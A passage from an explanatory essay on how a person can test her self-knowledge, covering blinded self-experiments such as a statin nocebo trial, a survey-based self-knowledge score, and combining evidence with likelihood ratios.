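So the method can change a person's answer, but she has only her own judgement to tell her whether the new answer is better. People may also stop reflecting too soon. A woman may feel that she has considered every consequence of her promotion when she has considered only three. Tarvirdians and colleagues had 40 people write about a major decision, such as whether to have children, and coded how many aspects they considered and how fully they developed each one. The participants thought their reflections were deeper and broader than the coding suggested. The researchers designed the coding scheme, though, so the size of this gap depends partly on how strict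 the scheme is.

### Hiding the cause

A person can sometimes run a blinded experiment on herself instead of a thought experiment. She switches between two treatments in random order, without knowing which one she is getting. Someone else prepares them, or she mixes up identical capsules marked with codes. She records her reactions every day and checks the codes only at the end.

In 2020, Frances Wood and her colleagues reported a trial of 60 patients who had stopped taking cholesterol-lowering statins because of side effects. Each patient received twelve bottles, one for each month. Four contained statins, four contained dummy pills, and four were empty. The patients scored their symptoms daily from 0 to 100.

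| Month | Average symptom score |
|---|---|
| No pills | 8.0 |
| Dummy pills | 15.4 |
| Statins | 16.3 |

Compared with taking nothing, statins raised the symptom score by 8.3 points and the dummy pills raised it by 7.4, about 90% as much. The patients did feel worse on the pills, but they were mostly wrong about the cause. They couldn't have discovered this by introspection, because an ache feels the same whether a drug or an expectation causes it. Half of them later started taking statins again.

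Blinding can fail if people work out what they are taking. In 2021, Balázs Szigeti and his colleagues published a study of 191 people taking very small doses of psychedelic drugs. The participants followed instructions for hiding the drug from themselves in capsules. Over four weeks, those taking the drug and those taking empty capsules improved by similar amounts. The drug seemed to improve mood slightly on the day people took it, but the researchers could explain this by participants correctly guessing what they had taken. Someone running such a trial on herself can check for this by writing down her guess each day, before she learns which capsules held the drug.

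The same procedure works for tastes. If the woman says she prefers one brand of coffee, a friend can pour both brands in random order on ten mornings, and she can say which cup she likes better. If she couldn't tell them apart, she would have about a 1% chance of choosing her brand nine or more times.

Values are much harder to test this way because a person can't be blinded to whether she is at her daughter's concert. But she can test some of her explanations. Suppose she says she stays at her firm because the cases are interesting, not because it is prestigious. A friend could collect thirty case descriptions, attach the name of a famous or an obscure firm to each at random, and ask her to rate how interesting each case sounds. If she rates the cases with famous names higher, prestige affects how interesting she finds the work. She might still behave differently with a real job offer, and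 thirty ratings would show only a large effect. She may also try to ignore the names because she knows what the test is about.

### A score for self-knowledge

All these tests check particular claims. *Limited Self-knowledge and Survey Response Behavior* (Falk, Henkel and colleagues, 2025) uses the pattern of a person's survey answers to estimate how well she knows herself in general, without checking any of the answers.

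In their model, a person has a true level of each trait, but looking inward gives her only a noisy signal of it. If she knows that the signal is noisy, she moves her answer towards what is normal for other people:

answer = (population average + τ × signal) / (1 + τ)

τ (tau) stands for self-knowledge, meaning how precise her signal is compared with how much the trait varies in the population. If τ is 1, she weights the signal and the population average equally. If it is 4, the signal gets 80% of the weight.

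Stable answers alone don't show that a person knows herself, because someone with no self-knowledge could give the average answer every time. Falk and colleagues therefore compare how much a person's answers differ between questions with how much they change when she answers the same question again. In their model, the ratio of these two variances equals τ.

Here are two invented people, each of whom rates three statements from 0 to 10 on two occasions.

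| | Ana | Bea |
|---|---|---|
| "I am outgoing" | 9, then 8 | 5, then 5 |
| "I worry a lot" | 2, then 3 | 5, then 6 |
| "I am tidy" | 5, then 5 | 5, then 4 |
| Variance between questions | 9.08 | 0.25 |
| Variance within questions | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Ratio | 27 | 0.75 |

Each of them changes two answers by a single point, so they are equally stable. But Ana's answers distinguish clearly between her traits, and Bea's hardly do. (The actual estimator needs more questions and includes corrections for small samples.)

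Nobody knows people's true traits, so Falk and colleagues first tested the idea with pictures of dots. They paid 297 people to estimate the number of dots in 15 pictures, each of which appeared four times. Some people saw each picture for 7.5 seconds and others saw a fainter version for half a second. The estimated τ, calculated only from people's answers, averaged 3.8 in the first group and 1.9 in the second. The answers explained 11% of the variation in the true numbers among people with a below-median τ and 40% among those above the median.

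The researchers then surveyed 740 Germans twice, a week apart. They estimated each person's τ from repeated answers to 15 questions about personality, and used it to predict whose answers to *other* questions would match their conduct. Participants rated their own altruism and divided €1 between themselves and a children's cancer charity. The self-ratings explained 13% of the variation in giving among people with a below-median τ, and 36% among those above the median. For risk, the self-ratings explained almost nothing in the lower half and only 2.6% in the upper half. For each of ten kinds of behaviour, including smoking and volunteering, self-ratings were more strongly linked to conduct in the upper half than in the full sample. Data from more than 21,000 people in a long-running German survey showed the same pattern for three kinds of behaviour.

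This is good evidence that some people's self-reports deserve more trust than others', and that researchers can partly identify whose. The score may also reflect how carefully people fill in surveys, since it was higher for those who showed more attention and effort.

One person's score is far less certain. If someone's true τ is 12, close to the survey median, and she answers 15 questions four times each, the researchers' formula gives a standard error of about 5.5, so her estimate could easily come out at 5 or 20. A person whose traits are all average would also score low, even if she knew herself perfectly.

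The score is least useful where the woman needs it most because, like a reliability figure, it can't detect a mistake she makes every time. If shame makes her rate her devotion to her family at 10 on every occasion, her score even goes up. Falk and colleagues show that some forms of social pressure leave their estimate unchanged, but others do change it.

### Combining sources

Each of these methods can fail, so the woman should use several. Using several helps her more if they fail for different reasons.

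Suppose she starts with even odds that her family really comes first (the figures here are invented). She then considers how likely each piece of evidence would be if that were true and if it were false.

| Evidence | If family comes first | If career comes first | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| She says that family comes first | 90% | 60% | 1.5 |
| Her husband thinks so too | 75% | 30% | 2.5 |
| She accepts a real offer to finish at five on the same pay | 80% | 20% | 4 |

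If the sources err independently, she can multiply the ratios: 1.5 × 2.5 × 4 = 15. The odds are then 15 to 1, a probability of about 94%. Her own statement counts least because many people in her position would say it whether or not it was true.

But her husband may believe it only because she has told him so for years. He would then agree with her whether or not it was true, so his ratio would be 1 and the odds would fall to 6 to 1, a probability of about 86%. A friend's rating adds most when the friend has seen her behavior for himself, such as what she does when a client calls during dinner.

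The same problem limits what she can gain by averaging. If *n* measures each have a standard error of *s*, and their errors correlate at *r*, then

standard error of the average = *s* × √((1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*) / *n*)

Suppose she measures how much she cares about her family in four ways, each with a standard error of 10 points. If the errors are independent, the average has a standard error of 5. If the errors correlate at 0.8, it is about 9.2, only slightly better than a single measure, and adding more measures of this kind couldn't bring it below 8.9. The errors in a questionnaire, a diary and a simulation built from an interview with her would probably correlate like this, because shame could affect what she writes or says in all three.

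So when she chooses the next test, she should ask what could have made all the earlier ones wrong. If shame could have distorted her answers, another questionnaire won't help much, but a real offer with money at stake might. If she was exhausted all spring, she could repeat the tests in the autumn. Disagreement between tests can be useful too. If she is often thinking about work when her phone prompts her at home, but she turns down extra work whenever she safely can, she may be afraid of losing her job rather than especially devoted to it. She could test that by checking whether the thoughts stop once her position is secure.
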